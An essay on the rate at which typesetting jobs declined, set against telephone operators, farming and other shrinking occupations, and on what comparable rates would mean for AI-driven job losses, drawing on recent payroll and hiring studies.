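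People who had been in the lowest-paid third of their occupation in 1985 lost more, between 8 and 11 per cent. The simplest economic theory predicts the opposite. If changing jobs cost nothing, the best typists would lose most when typing disappeared, because a bad typist gives up little by becoming a cashier. Edin and colleagues suggest that changing jobs is costly, and that people who would do well in a new occupation find work in it faster. The Linotype had also done most harm to the compositors who were slowest to master it.

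### Does the Swedish average apply to printers?

Edin and colleagues mention typists, telephone operators, machine fitters and seamstresses among the occupations that declined sharply, but no printing trade. Their data probably include Swedish typesetters, since the matching covered 91 per cent of workers, but they report no separate result for that group.

The typical decline in the study was also much milder than what happened to typesetting. Employment in the declining Swedish occupations ended up roughly 18 to 33 per cent lower than it would have been if they had kept pace with the others. American prepress technicians lost 65 per cent of their jobs between 2006 and 2025. The study's estimates can give a rough idea of what a larger fall might cost:

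average loss of earnings = e × ln(N0/N1)

Here N0 and N1 are employment at the start and end, and e is between 0.08 and 0.13. For a fall from 71,000 jobs to 24,700, the logarithm is 1.06, which gives a loss of between 8 and 14 per cent. This extrapolates the Swedish results well beyond the declines they mostly cover. The loss could easily be higher for unionised compositors, who stood to lose an unusually good wage as well as an occupation.

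An average also doesn't show how unevenly losses are spread. If nine out of ten workers find an equally good job and the tenth loses half of their career earnings, the average loss is 5 per cent.

Age also matters, because the Swedish workers still had most of their careers ahead of them in 1985, whereas many of New York's printers were in their fifties when they signed the 1974 contract. A printer who lost his job at 57 and never found another would have lost all his earnings from then until retirement. Sweden also spent heavily on retraining the unemployed, which may have reduced their losses, although the same researchers estimated similarly modest losses in the United States, with less certainty.

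For these reasons, the study is encouraging about ordinary occupational decline but a poor guide to what would have happened to older compositors without job guarantees. It suggests that a guarantee was most valuable to the people least able to find another job, who were also the most likely to keep their guarantee.

### The people who never got in

New York's newspapers took on no apprentices after the 1960s. The last people to join their composing rooms were substitutes who became permanent under the 1974 contract. If 3.5 per cent of the 1,785 workers with guaranteed jobs had left each year, replacing them would have meant hiring about 535 people in the first ten years.

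Technology would have eliminated most of those vacancies under any contract. But each page still took about eight hours of printers' time, and workers with guaranteed jobs did all of that work. Newcomers could have learned to do much of it in a few weeks, so the guarantee did keep some of them out of jobs, even if those jobs would not have lasted a whole career.

Each of them lost the difference between a printer's wage and whatever they earned instead. This was probably much less than an older compositor would have lost through dismissal, which is a good argument for protecting the older workers. But the people who bore this loss had no vote on the contract.

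Closing the trade to newcomers also kept its membership almost entirely white and male. Apprenticeships had usually passed through families. Hochwald found only three women working as newspaper printers in the city. One of the last men hired recalled that a Black applicant and a Puerto Rican applicant had been ahead of him on the waiting list in the 1960s, but both had taken other jobs before their turn came. Another printer suspected that examiners had deliberately failed minority apprentices.

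The newsroom was taking over the typing and was still hiring. *The New York Times* increased women's share of its editorial staff from 13 per cent in 1971 to 31 per cent in 1977, under pressure from a discrimination lawsuit and the women's group behind it. The composing room hired nobody, so a similar campaign there could have achieved little.

Counts of displaced workers leave out people who would have entered the trade but never did. Someone who would have become a compositor in 1975 but became a clerk instead is recorded only as a clerk. The Swedish study also misses these people, because its sample includes only people who already had an occupation and excludes anyone under 25.

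Retired printers also lost benefits when young people stopped joining the union, because working members' dues paid for them. The ITU had run the Union Printers Home in Colorado Springs since 1892, housing old and sick members for free. According to Westword, the home had more than 400 residents at its peak in the 1960s. Members stopped contributing to it after the union merged into the Communications Workers of America in 1986, and its hospital unit closed three years later. By the 1990s the home was open to the public, and the fifty or so printers still there paid the same as everybody else.

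## Was this fast compared with other occupations that declined?

In its last decades, typesetting declined faster than farming did over the twentieth century, and faster than nearly nine in ten American occupations did between 1999 and 2018, though a few jobs have disappeared even faster.

The table compares this decline with four other well-known cases. The half-lives are calculated from numbers of workers, using the same formula as before. The peak is the census year in which the occupation had its largest share of American employment.

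| US occupation | Peak | Fall in numbers | Half-life | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepress technicians, who succeeded compositors | 1930 (compositors) | 71,000 to 24,700, 2006–25 | 12 years | Layout software, then falling demand for print |
| Telephone companies' operators | 1950 (all operators) | 182,000 to 153,000, 1930–40 | 39 years | Dial telephones |
| White, American-born women aged 16 to 25 among them | | 108,000 to 42,000, 1930–40 | 7 years | Dial telephones |
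| Secretaries and typists | 1970 | No consistent count | Unknown | Word processing and email |
| Elevator operators | Unknown | A separate occupation in 1950, gone by 2010 | Unknown | Automatic lifts |
| Farmers and farm labourers | Before 1880 | 12.8 million to 1.6 million, 1910–2000 | 30 years | Machinery, and limited demand for food |

A half-life can't be calculated for typists because statisticians have sometimes counted them with secretaries and sometimes separately. The closest evidence is for related jobs. *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (Deming, Ong and Summers, 2024) found that jobs such as secretary and administrative assistant had more than halved as a share of employment since 1990. Their share halved in less than 34 years, but their number fell more slowly because total employment was growing. A half-life can't be calculated for elevator operators either, because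 census statisticians merge an occupation into a broader category once it becomes very small, which hides the end of its decline.

The periods also differ, which makes farming's decline look slower by comparison. Its half-life of 30 years is an average over nine decades, while the 12 years for prepress technicians covers only the two decades when they declined fastest. From 1970 to 2025 the prepress trades together declined by at most 3.8 per cent a year, a half-life of 18 years or more. Farming declined much faster than its average between 1940 and 1970, when its share of employment fell from roughly 16 per cent to 3 per cent, or more than 5 per cent a year, though some of that fall was due to growth in other jobs.

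Farming also lost about 11 million workers, more than 60 times as many as the prepress trades have lost since 1970.

### Telephone operators, one city at a time

In 1920 about 2 per cent of America's working women were telephone operators, who connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Dial telephones let callers connect their own calls, by sending electrical pulses that moved switches at the exchange to complete the circuit. The telephone company needed two or three years to prepare an exchange for dialling, but the changeover, called a cutover, took only a few minutes.

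*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) dates these cutovers using company records and more than 26,000 pages of local newspapers. It concentrates on 2,845 cities of up to 100,000 people, where everybody usually changed to dial at once. By 1940, 261 of these cities had changed to dial. The paper compares employment before and after each cutover with employment in cities that still had manual exchanges.

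Larger cities generally switched to dial telephone exchanges earlier, so the comparison adjusts for population. But similar cities could switch at very different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got its first dial exchange in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, did not get one until March 1939.

After a cutover, the number of young women working as operators in the city immediately fell by 50 to 80 per cent. The remaining operators handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies, work that required more experience.

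To learn what happened to the existing operators, Feigenbaum and Gross had to follow women from one census to the next, which was hard because many changed their surname when they married. Family trees from the genealogy website FamilySearch let them trace about 27,000 operators for ten years. They compared the operators with other working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods.

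Ten years later, operators whose city had changed to dial were 8 percentage points less likely to still be telephone company operators than those whose city had not. Most operators would have left the job by then anyway, so the 8 points represent about a third of those who would otherwise have stayed. Women over 25 fared worst, and were about 7 points less likely to have any job. Those who still worked were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation, measured by each occupation's typical pay because the census did not collect individual wages until 1940.

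A much smaller government survey from 1933 suggests something similar. Of 78 displaced operators in two cities, 51 had jobs a year later, 18 of them with the telephone company. Many had been unemployed in between and now earned less.

Young women who reached working age after the cutover did better. The proportion with jobs was almost exactly what it would have been without dial telephones. Among those who worked, the share employed as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share working as waitresses rose by 0.8 points and the share working as typists or secretaries by 0.5. Smaller gains among beauticians and office machine operators made up the rest.

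Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new uses for the available workers. Most of the additional secretarial jobs were in industries that had not employed secretaries before. Other jobs made up for less of the loss in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression.

The estimate for total employment has a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points either way, and the operators' jobs had employed only about 0.7 per cent of all young women in these cities. The best estimate is that other jobs fully replaced the lost ones, but the data do not firmly rule out that nothing replaced them.

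### How printing differed

Printing also changed one workplace at a time, often overnight, while the national change took decades. But newspapers converted faster than the Bell system, AT&T's telephone network. They abandoned hot metal within about 25 years of the first computerised typesetting, whereas Bell took almost 60 years to replace all its manual exchanges with dial equipment. Dial served 32 per cent of Bell telephones by 1930 and 60 per cent by 1940, and the last manual exchanges remained in use until 1978.

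In separate research on AT&T, Feigenbaum and Gross attribute this slowness to the close ties between the operators' work and almost everything else the company did. Dial exchanges were also profitable only in larger markets at first. The company had to give customers new telephones and new numbers and print new directories, whereas a newspaper could replace its composing room without its readers having to do anything.

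Operators also changed jobs far more often than compositors. According to AT&T's internal memos, turnover was as high as 40 per cent a year. At that rate, an exchange that stopped hiring would lose half its operators in 16 months, and nearly four fifths in three years. A composing room that lost 3.5 per cent of its workers a year would take almost 20 years to lose half. Unlike a newspaper, a telephone company could therefore, in principle, make most of its job cuts through ordinary departures while it prepared for the cutover.

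But turnover was high only on average. A smaller group of older women had made operating a career, and they had the most to lose, like the older compositors who could not easily start again.

In both trades, the workforce grew older as recruitment shrank. The number of young women in the table fell by 61 per cent in the 1930s, while the number of other telephone company operators rose from about 74,000 to 110,000. Many of these other operators had probably been among the young operators of 1930.

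City size was the main influence on when a telephone exchange changed to dial, but at newspapers a strong union could delay the new equipment. The union could also win better terms for its members, so it would be harder there to separate the effect of automation from the effect of the union.

### A collapse during the calmest decades

The American labour market as a whole was unusually stable while prepress jobs were disappearing. Deming and colleagues measured this with an index they call churn. They divided all workers into 20 broad occupational groups, calculated each group's share of employment at the start and end of a decade, and added up the changes, ignoring whether they were gains or losses:

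churn = sum of |share at end − share at start|

Sales occupations, for example, fell from 10.8 per cent of employment in 2012 to 9.1 per cent in 2022, which adds 1.7 percentage points to churn. Business occupations grew from 4.4 to 5.8 per cent, which adds another 1.4.

By this measure, the most disruptive period since 1880 was 1940 to 1970, when people were still leaving farms in large numbers, railway jobs were disappearing and office work was growing. The years from 1990 to 2017 were the calmest. Deming and colleagues say this is because the earlier changes were so extreme, not because little has changed in recent decades.

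Typesetting was too small to affect the result. If all 203,000 prepress workers of 1970 had kept their jobs until 1990 and then lost them by 2000, the loss would have been less than 0.2 per cent of employment. Even counting the matching gains in other occupations, this would have added less than 0.4 points to churn, about a quarter of what the decline in sales jobs added between 2012 and 2022.

Because the groups are broad, the index also misses some job changes completely. A compositor who retrained as a press operator would have stayed in the production workers group and added nothing to churn. The index doesn't measure how hard it was to change jobs either. Farm workers often had to move to a city, and an older compositor might have found no comparable job anywhere.

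A low churn figure means that workers are moving slowly between large groups of occupations. Many individual occupations could still be collapsing. The index is therefore a good way to judge whether a technology is transforming the whole economy, but a poor guide to the risk facing one trade.

### Automated, or handed to somebody else?

Automation rarely eliminates an entire occupation. Bessen compared the 271 occupations in the 1950 census with those that remained in 2010 and found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared mainly because machines took over the work. Others disappeared because people no longer wanted the service, as with boarding-house keepers, or because a different technology made them obsolete, as with telegraph operators.

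Bessen classes typesetting as partial automation, with designers taking over the rest of the work, and this fits the evidence well. Typesetters are closer to telephone operators, whose customers began to do part of the work themselves, than to elevator operators, whose job machines took over completely.

Bessen's count of one in 271 excludes jobs that technology destroyed by making the whole service obsolete. It also excludes occupations that shrank but survived, such as the prepress trades, which have lost about 88 per cent of their workers since 1970. The count is strong evidence that machines seldom do everything a job involves, but it gives little reason to think that occupations are safe from technology.

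There is reason to doubt predictions based on what machines could do in principle. In 2013 the economist Carl Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne judged 37 occupations fully automatable with existing technology, including accountants, bank loan officers and couriers. Three years later, Bessen noted that none had been completely automated.

### Remembered because it collapsed

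Typesetting is a famous example of technological displacement because most of its jobs disappeared. If compositors had survived the computer as they survived the Linotype, few people would cite them today. The trade's rate of decline therefore does not show what usually happens to an occupation when new technology arrives. Telephone and elevator operators became standard examples for the same reason, so adding them to the comparison does not remove the bias.

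A better test starts with all occupations, or with a list chosen before anyone knows the outcome. In 2022 the Bureau of Labor Statistics tried both.

It first collected 27 occupations that influential writers on automation had cited as vulnerable to robots and AI, including truck drivers, translators, lawyers and cashiers. Together, employment in these occupations grew by 7.5 per cent between 2008 and 2018, slightly faster than the 6.6 per cent for all jobs. The number of interpreters and translators rose by 49 per cent. These figures predate today's language models, so they can only be used to test the earlier predictions.

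The Bureau had forecast growth of 7.8 per cent for the whole group, which was almost exactly right, but it badly underestimated the steepest declines. It expected 11 per cent fewer telemarketers, and there were 51 per cent fewer. It expected 3 per cent fewer computer programmers, and there were 41 per cent fewer, perhaps partly because employers were giving more people the title of software developer. It also underestimated the declines in printing jobs. But picking out the steepest declines afterwards is unfair to the forecasters, because they also expected a slight fall in the number of freight and warehouse labourers, which rose by 27 per cent.

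The Bureau then looked at all 669 occupations it could follow consistently from 1999 to 2018. The table shows where the printing occupations would fall in that distribution, although their figures cover somewhat different years.

| Change per decade, 1999–2018 | Occupations | Share of 1999 jobs | Printing occupations with a similar rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fell by 50% or more | 21 | 1.0% | Desktop publishers, 2002–25 (59%) |
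| Fell by 30 to 50% | 58 | 6.3% | Prepress technicians, 2006–25 (43%) |
| Fell by 20 to 30% | 49 | 4.7% | |
| Fell by 10 to 20% | 62 | 5.3% | Compositors, 1960–70 (16%) |
| Fell by less than 10% | 92 | 16.0% | |
| Grew or stayed level | 387 | 66.8% | |

Prepress technicians were among the fastest-declining eighth of occupations, and desktop publishers were among the fastest-declining 3 per cent. Most occupations grew. A forecaster who applied the prepress rate to a randomly chosen occupation would nearly always predict too steep a fall.

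This base rate covers all occupations, and one whose main task has just been automated is at greater risk than average. To measure that risk, researchers would need a list of such occupations drawn up before anyone knew which would shrink, so that it includes those that later grew.

Choosing only occupations that survived would create the opposite bias. Bessen's favourite example is the bank teller. Cash machines took over much of the tellers' work but made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches. By Bessen's count, the number of full-time-equivalent tellers grew by 2 per cent a year from 2000 until at least the early 2010s. Such growth can mislead people about what comes next. Telephone companies employed about 135,000 operators in 1920 and 182,000 in 1930, though almost a third of Bell telephones had changed to dial by then.

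## What does the rate imply for change driven by AI?

If AI shrank an occupation as fast as computers shrank typesetting, the loss could be hard to see after four years and would be severe after twenty. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, bringing generative AI into ordinary offices. Four years later, employment in the jobs most exposed to AI, those where it could do or speed up much of the work, has not collapsed. But employers in several countries are hiring fewer young people for these jobs.

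### A million workers at typesetting's pace

The table shows what would happen to an occupation of 1,000,000 people at three rates from the history of typesetting, listed from slowest to fastest.

| Rate taken from | Annual decline | Jobs left after 4 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositors, 1960–70 | 1.7% | 930,000 | 840,000 | 710,000 |
| Prepress technicians, 2006–25 | 5.4% | 800,000 | 570,000 | 330,000 |
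| Desktop publishers, 2010–20 | 9.6% | 670,000 | 360,000 | 130,000 |

At the slowest rate, employers could achieve the whole decline by not replacing some of the workers who left anyway, as they could have with compositors. Employment would fall by less than 2 per cent in the first year, but if 3.5 per cent of workers normally left each year, hiring would fall by about half, so people trying to enter the occupation would be the first to notice.

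Official surveys might miss the fall in employment for years. Suppose a survey's estimate for this occupation is usually within 5 per cent of the truth. The difference between two such estimates then has a margin of error of about 7 per cent. A decline of 1.7 per cent a year would take more than four years to exceed that margin, while a decline of 5.4 per cent a year would take about 16 months.

Suppose that in 2022 someone thought three futures for the occupation were equally likely: no effect, the slowest rate and the middle rate. Four years later, this survey shows no clear fall. That person should now practically rule out the middle rate but give the slowest rate a chance of about 36 per cent, slightly more than the original one third.

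Even this assumes that a decline would have started in 2022 and kept a constant pace. In percentage terms, typesetting probably declined fastest more than 20 years after newspapers began using computers. If the million jobs declined at the slowest rate for one decade and at the middle rate for the next, about 480,000 would be left, and most of the loss would come in the second decade.

### Four years without a collapse

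*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses American payroll records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. The records cover firms that used the payroll company ADP continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper divides occupations into five groups by AI exposure. Its main measure of exposure is based on whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes, with half weight given to tasks for which the model would need extra software.

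Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 6 per cent in the whole sample. At the compositors' rate of decline it would have fallen by 6 per cent, and at the prepress technicians' rate by 18 per cent. The most exposed occupations are not yet declining as a group, although some individual ones may be. They look more like compositors in the 1950s, whose number rose slightly while their share of the labour force fell. The sample probably overstates growth because it includes only firms that survived the whole period.

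In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) compared industries instead of occupations. Across 72 American industries, workplaces that were open before ChatGPT lost jobs equal to 13.6 per cent of 2019 employment between late 2022 and early 2026, but new workplaces added more jobs than that. For each standard deviation of extra exposure to AI, an industry's existing workplaces lost a further 1.1 percentage points. The standard error was 1.9 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss 2.6 points smaller to one 4.8 points larger. Exposure made no clear difference to hiring at new workplaces either.

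Esposito and Zhang then used a model of the economy to estimate what effect they should have expected to see. In the model, AI becomes 50 per cent more efficient in its use of computing power, and starting a new project takes less effort. If the efficiency gain arrives at once, paid hours across the economy fall by 4.6 per cent. If it spreads over seven years, hours never fall by more than about 0.2 per cent, and they recover by about the seventh year. The payroll figures rule out the sudden gain, but Esposito and Zhang point out that slow diffusion and no effect would look the same in those figures.

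Industry totals are also a poor measure of one occupation's decline. Commercial printing added jobs until 1998 while typesetting firms were losing them.

Studies of occupations have wide margins of error too. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026) re-estimates several studies that found no effect. For one, covering early 2022 to early 2026, the response of employment to AI exposure was 0.013 on a logarithmic scale, which is close to zero. But the 95 per cent interval ran from −0.050 to 0.076, which is consistent with a moderate fall or rise in employment.

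### Fewer jobs for the young

The ADP records do show a loss among the youngest workers. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the others. Employment in the exposed group was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89 rather than 110, from a starting level of 100). About half of that gap comes from growth in the other occupations.

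Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap for experienced workers. Young workers fell behind mainly because employers hired fewer of them, rather than because more left or lost their jobs. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

Employment of these young workers fell by 5.7 per cent a year relative to their peers in less exposed jobs, slightly faster than employment of prepress technicians did. But the comparison exaggerates the threat to whole occupations. If people aged 22 to 25 make up 8 per cent of an occupation, losing 11 per cent of them cuts its total employment by less than 1 per cent. A fall in hiring also shows up faster in a narrow age group, because everyone in it grows too old for it within four years.

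Esposito and Zhang report another estimate that does cover all ages, from Revelio Labs, a workforce data company that repeated the ADP analysis using workers' profiles. By August 2026 it found a gap of 20 per cent for the youngest workers and 7 per cent for all workers in the most exposed occupations. The second figure works out at 1.9 per cent a year, close to the compositors' rate in the 1960s, but it measures only a relative loss, whereas the number of compositors actually fell.

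French employers have also cut back on hiring the young. *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that France's central bank published in October 2026, examined hiring on permanent contracts. The figures, reported in Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026), cover more than 1,500 occupations. Permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 had fallen by 28.3 per cent since November 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI, and by 7.5 per cent in the least exposed. The gap was much smaller for older workers.

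Fewer employment contracts were also ending in France, and total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment at other firms. This complicates the result, because employers have fewer vacancies to fill when fewer workers leave, whether or not they use AI.

Statistics Canada examined labour force surveys from January 2006 to August 2026 and found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased departures, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). Between the six months before ChatGPT's release and the six months before August 2026, the hiring rate for workers aged 15 to 29 fell from 4 to 3.3 per cent in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2 to 3 per cent in the jobs where AI was most likely to replace people. If AI were the main cause, hiring should have fallen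 more in the second group.

The Bank of Canada, however, found that unemployed people were having more trouble finding work in highly exposed occupations. According to The Logic, the gap in job-finding rates between the most and least exposed workers grew from 2.2 percentage points in 2015–19 to 13.9 points in 2025. Workers in both groups lost or left their jobs at almost the same rate. Both findings can be true because the Bank studied unemployed people's chances of finding work, not the rate at which employers hired young people. Its researchers did not claim that AI alone was responsible.

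### What else could explain it?

The timing makes it harder to blame AI for the fall in employment. Iscenko and Millet (2026) found that American vacancies in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT appeared. In their view, employment fell later because employers had already stopped replacing people who left.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap was still widening in mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked. They also found that by November 2022 exposed occupations had only returned to their pre-pandemic relative position, so the later fall was more than a correction. These are good answers to the claim that the whole decline is a delayed effect of conditions in 2022, but they do not show how much of the decline AI caused. Brynjolfsson and colleagues themselves call their results descriptive.

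Recessions have produced a similar pattern without any help from AI. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, used official American data to compare young workers with older ones, and exposed industries with the rest. They calculated

R = (log young exposed − log young other) − (log older exposed − log older other)

where each term is the logarithm of a group's employment. If R falls, young workers have lost ground in exposed industries by more than older workers have. This removes any change that affects all young workers equally.

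| Period | Change in R | Approximate relative loss for the young |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 recession and aftermath | −0.168 | 15% |
| 2008–09 recession and aftermath | −0.193 | 18% |
| 2021–22 to late 2025 | −0.178 | 16% |

The same industries had therefore cut young workers twice before, by about as much. But the United States had no recession this time, and the recent change was larger than Meng and Chen usually found outside downturns. Exposed industries also cut older workers after the earlier recessions, whereas older workers' employment seems to have held up this time. Something unusual is probably happening to young workers, though Meng and Chen conclude that they cannot attribute it to AI from their data. They also made a separate estimate from the national household survey, which was −0.127 but shrank to −0.020 when they gave small and large groups equal weight.

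Pandemic hiring also distorts the comparison. Canadian employers' hiring rate for coding jobs was above 5 per cent in 2020 and 2021, then fell from 2.5 per cent in 2022 to 1.9 per cent in 2026. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the Statistics Canada study, thinks firms may simply have hired too many people. *Is it AI or is it remote work that’s spiking youth unemployment?* (Dobson, 2026) reports research suggesting that working from home weakens employers' incentive to hire young staff. The American gap remains after Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for remote work, but it shrinks when they allow for how much education each occupation requires.

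Employers' own explanations for job cuts are unreliable too. The French Treasury warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) that firms sometimes blame AI for redundancies they are making for other reasons.

None of the rival causes easily explains why American losses are concentrated where people use AI to replace a task. This pattern is the best evidence for an effect of AI, but it is not strong. Meng and Chen looked for the same pattern in the household survey and found a difference in the same direction, but it was too imprecise to rely on.

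### Is this the end of apprenticeship again?

Weak hiring of young workers closely resembles what happened to printing apprentices. Employers in New York and West Germany stopped or sharply cut apprentice training while most compositors still had jobs, so the trade closed to newcomers well before it disappeared. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) makes the same point in a discussion of robots, arguing that stable employment can hide the fact that an occupation is closing to a new generation.

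Reduced hiring alone can shrink an occupation about as fast as typesetting shrank in the early years of its decline. If 7 per cent of workers leave each year and employers normally replace them all, a 28 per cent cut in hiring shrinks the workforce by about 2 per cent a year. If employers make the same percentage cut only in hiring young people, who normally fill half the vacancies, the workforce shrinks by about 1 per cent a year. The French decline in permanent hires would have a smaller effect, because fewer people are leaving and some newcomers may be on temporary contracts.

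The comparison is limited because publishers and unions in New York expected little work for the next generation and had agreed that jobs could go unfilled. Most employers today have made no such agreement, and many may only be waiting for better business conditions.

Employers today may also still need to replace skilled workers who leave, whereas newspapers that had computerised did not need new compositors. If AI does the work of a junior analyst but not of a senior one, firms will eventually run short of senior analysts, because senior analysts start as juniors. Firms would then have to hire and train juniors again, or find another way to teach the job. The end of apprenticeship in printing is therefore a good precedent only if AI goes on to do the senior work too.

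### How quickly has AI reached the workplace?

American workers adopted generative AI faster than the personal computer and about as fast as the internet. Esposito and Zhang measure adoption of each technology from its first usable product. For generative AI, they use February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model.

| Technology | Clock starts | Share of workers using it at work | Years since start |
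|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | 1977 | 25% in 1984 | 7 |
| | | 46% in 1993 | 16 |
| Internet | 1995 | 26% in 2000 | 5 |
| | | 42% in 2001 | 6 |
| Generative AI | 2019 | 33% in mid-2024 | 5 |
| | | 45% in spring 2026 | 7 |

The starting date matters a great deal. Hardly anyone could have used GPT-2 for office work. If we count instead from the launch of the product that became the mass standard, generative AI took three and a half years from ChatGPT to reach 45 per cent of workers, while the personal computer took 12 years from IBM's PC in 1981. By this measure, AI is spreading more than three times as fast.

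Firms are adopting AI more slowly than their employees. The share of American businesses using AI in any part of their work rose from 17 per cent in November 2025 to 24 per cent in October 2026. French firms seem to be well ahead, but the French survey leaves out businesses with fewer than 20 employees. Genre and Parpais (2026) report that about two thirds of the firms surveyed were using generative AI early in 2026, and that 31 per cent of those users, or only about a fifth of all the firms surveyed, had already seen productivity gains.

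These figures count anyone who uses AI at work, even just to tidy up an email. Newspapers' early computers would also have counted as adoption, though they saved little. A high rate of use shows that AI could spread quickly through more demanding work, but not that it has.

### What slowed typesetting, and would it slow AI?

Terminals and typesetting machines were expensive, and small papers waited years for prices to fall. Most offices already have the computers they need for AI. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) puts the number of active digital devices at 8.4 billion and argues that AI's users need no new physical equipment. AI companies need enormous data centres, but customers can rent small amounts of their capacity. This difference in equipment points clearly towards faster change with AI.

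**Reorganising the work.** An employer must also pay someone to check what AI produces. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a firm uses AI for a task only if

computing cost + (hourly wage × hours of checking) < hourly wage × hours to do the task by hand

Suppose an employee paid $40 an hour takes an hour to do a task. If AI does it for $4 of computing and the employee checks the result in 15 minutes, the cost falls to $14. If checking takes 50 minutes, the cost is about $37, and even free computing would only reduce it to about $33. Checking would then limit the savings, as typing did for publishers in the 1960s.

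Publishers removed that bottleneck with direct input. Firms might reduce checking in a similar way, by redesigning the work so that errors matter less or are easier to spot, or they might get more reliable AI. Offices don't have to remove heavy machinery to do this, but managers still have to change who does what. Genre and Parpais think this is now a bigger challenge for French firms than adopting AI. The need to reorganise suggests a delay, though probably a shorter one than in printing.

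**Contracts and law.** New York's publishers could not automate freely until the compositors gave up their veto in exchange for job guarantees. Few American office workers outside government belong to a union, so most employers can introduce AI without their workers' agreement. Doctors and lawyers have some protection because the law often requires a licensed person to take responsibility for their work. In countries where dismissing people is expensive, employers are more likely to stop hiring than to dismiss staff, which spreads the decline in jobs over a longer time. On balance, this points towards faster change in the United States and, less clearly, in Europe.

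**Breadth.** Each machine that compositors faced did one or two tasks, and the next task disappeared only when another machine arrived. A single AI system can draft a report, check its figures and lay it out. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) argues that AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, threaten whole workflows. Its measure of exposure covers 236 occupations and accounts for how much of a workflow agents can complete and how quickly firms adopt them. Its forecasts come from a model, not from observed job losses, and the paper says that past predictions of automation were usually right about the direction and wrong about the timing.

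The breadth of exposure matters because a worker who loses only a few tasks can spend more time on the others. Meng and Chen cite research inside firms which found that exposure concentrated in a few tasks did less harm to an occupation. Most of these studies rate exposure to GPT-4, a model from 2023, so they may leave out work that newer systems can do. This is the strongest reason to expect AI to move faster than typesetting technology.

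**Demand.** Lower costs can create enough new business to save jobs, as they did after the Linotype. If prices fall in proportion to the labour needed, then

L1/L0 = a^(1 − e)

Here L1/L0 is employment afterwards as a share of employment before, a is the labour needed per unit of output as a share of its old level, and e measures how strongly customers respond to a lower price. If AI cuts the labour per unit by 30 per cent, a is 0.7. Employment then falls by 16 per cent if e is 0.5, stays the same if e is 1 and rises by 20 per cent if e is 1.5.

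Computer programming is one of the few exposed industries where this response may already be visible. Insee (2026), the French statistics office, reports that the industry's output, measured by value added, is rising in both France and the United States while its employment has started to fall. Growth has so far not prevented job losses, although over-hiring during the pandemic may partly explain them. However, Meng and Chen cite a study in which firms that adopted Copilot, an AI coding assistant, hired more junior software engineers. Demand could raise or lower the rate, and its effect probably differs between occupations.

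Young women who might have become telephone operators became typists or waitresses instead. A typist displaced by AI may find the closest alternative jobs shrinking too. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of typists to fall by 34.4 per cent between 2025 and 2035, data entry keyers by 25.5 per cent, order clerks by 17.5 per cent and payroll clerks by 15.9 per cent.

This would make the decline more painful, but not necessarily faster. People with nowhere to go hold on to their jobs, so employers lose fewer workers through attrition. If 10 per cent leave each year, an employer can shrink its workforce by 5.4 per cent a year, the rate for prepress technicians, and still hire some newcomers. If only 4 per cent leave, it must stop hiring and also dismiss people, or accept a slower decline.

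### The case for faster change

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years (cited in an earlier version of Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025). Losing half in five years means losing 13 per cent a year, which is faster than any national rate of decline in the history of typesetting.

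People who expect such rapid change argue that AI needs little new equipment, covers many tasks at once and keeps improving while firms are adopting it. On one widely used test of software engineering, AI systems solved 4.4 per cent of the problems in 2023 and 71.7 per cent in 2024.

Employment has not yet fallen at the rate Amodei forecast. The shortfall among young workers in exposed American jobs grew from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent in June 2026, which means their relative employment fell at a rate of about 5 per cent a year. The forecast could still come true, but job losses would have to accelerate sharply, with most of them coming near the end of the five years.

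A recession could bring that about. The economist David Deming expects companies to demand far more from office workers when the next recession squeezes them, and employers would then be acting on several years of AI progress at once. Deming and Lawrence Summers built an index of occupational change and found that it was unusually low from 1990 to 2017 but had picked up again from 2019. According to Harvard Gazette's *Is AI already shaking up labor market?*, retail sales jobs fell from 7.5 to 5.7 per cent of American employment between 2013 and 2023. The share of this very large occupation therefore shrank by 2.7 per cent a year, though online shopping explains much of the fall.

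### The case for similar or slower change

Esposito and Zhang expect the effect on total employment to be small and temporary, because new firms create jobs while existing ones cut them. By 1998, American firms that had first hired somebody in 1978 or later accounted for 42 per cent of payroll jobs. Studies they cite have found 10 to 20 per cent more new businesses in the industries where AI is most useful to founders, although the increase has not yet appeared in payroll data. Both economists work for micro1, an AI company, but their argument relies mainly on public data.

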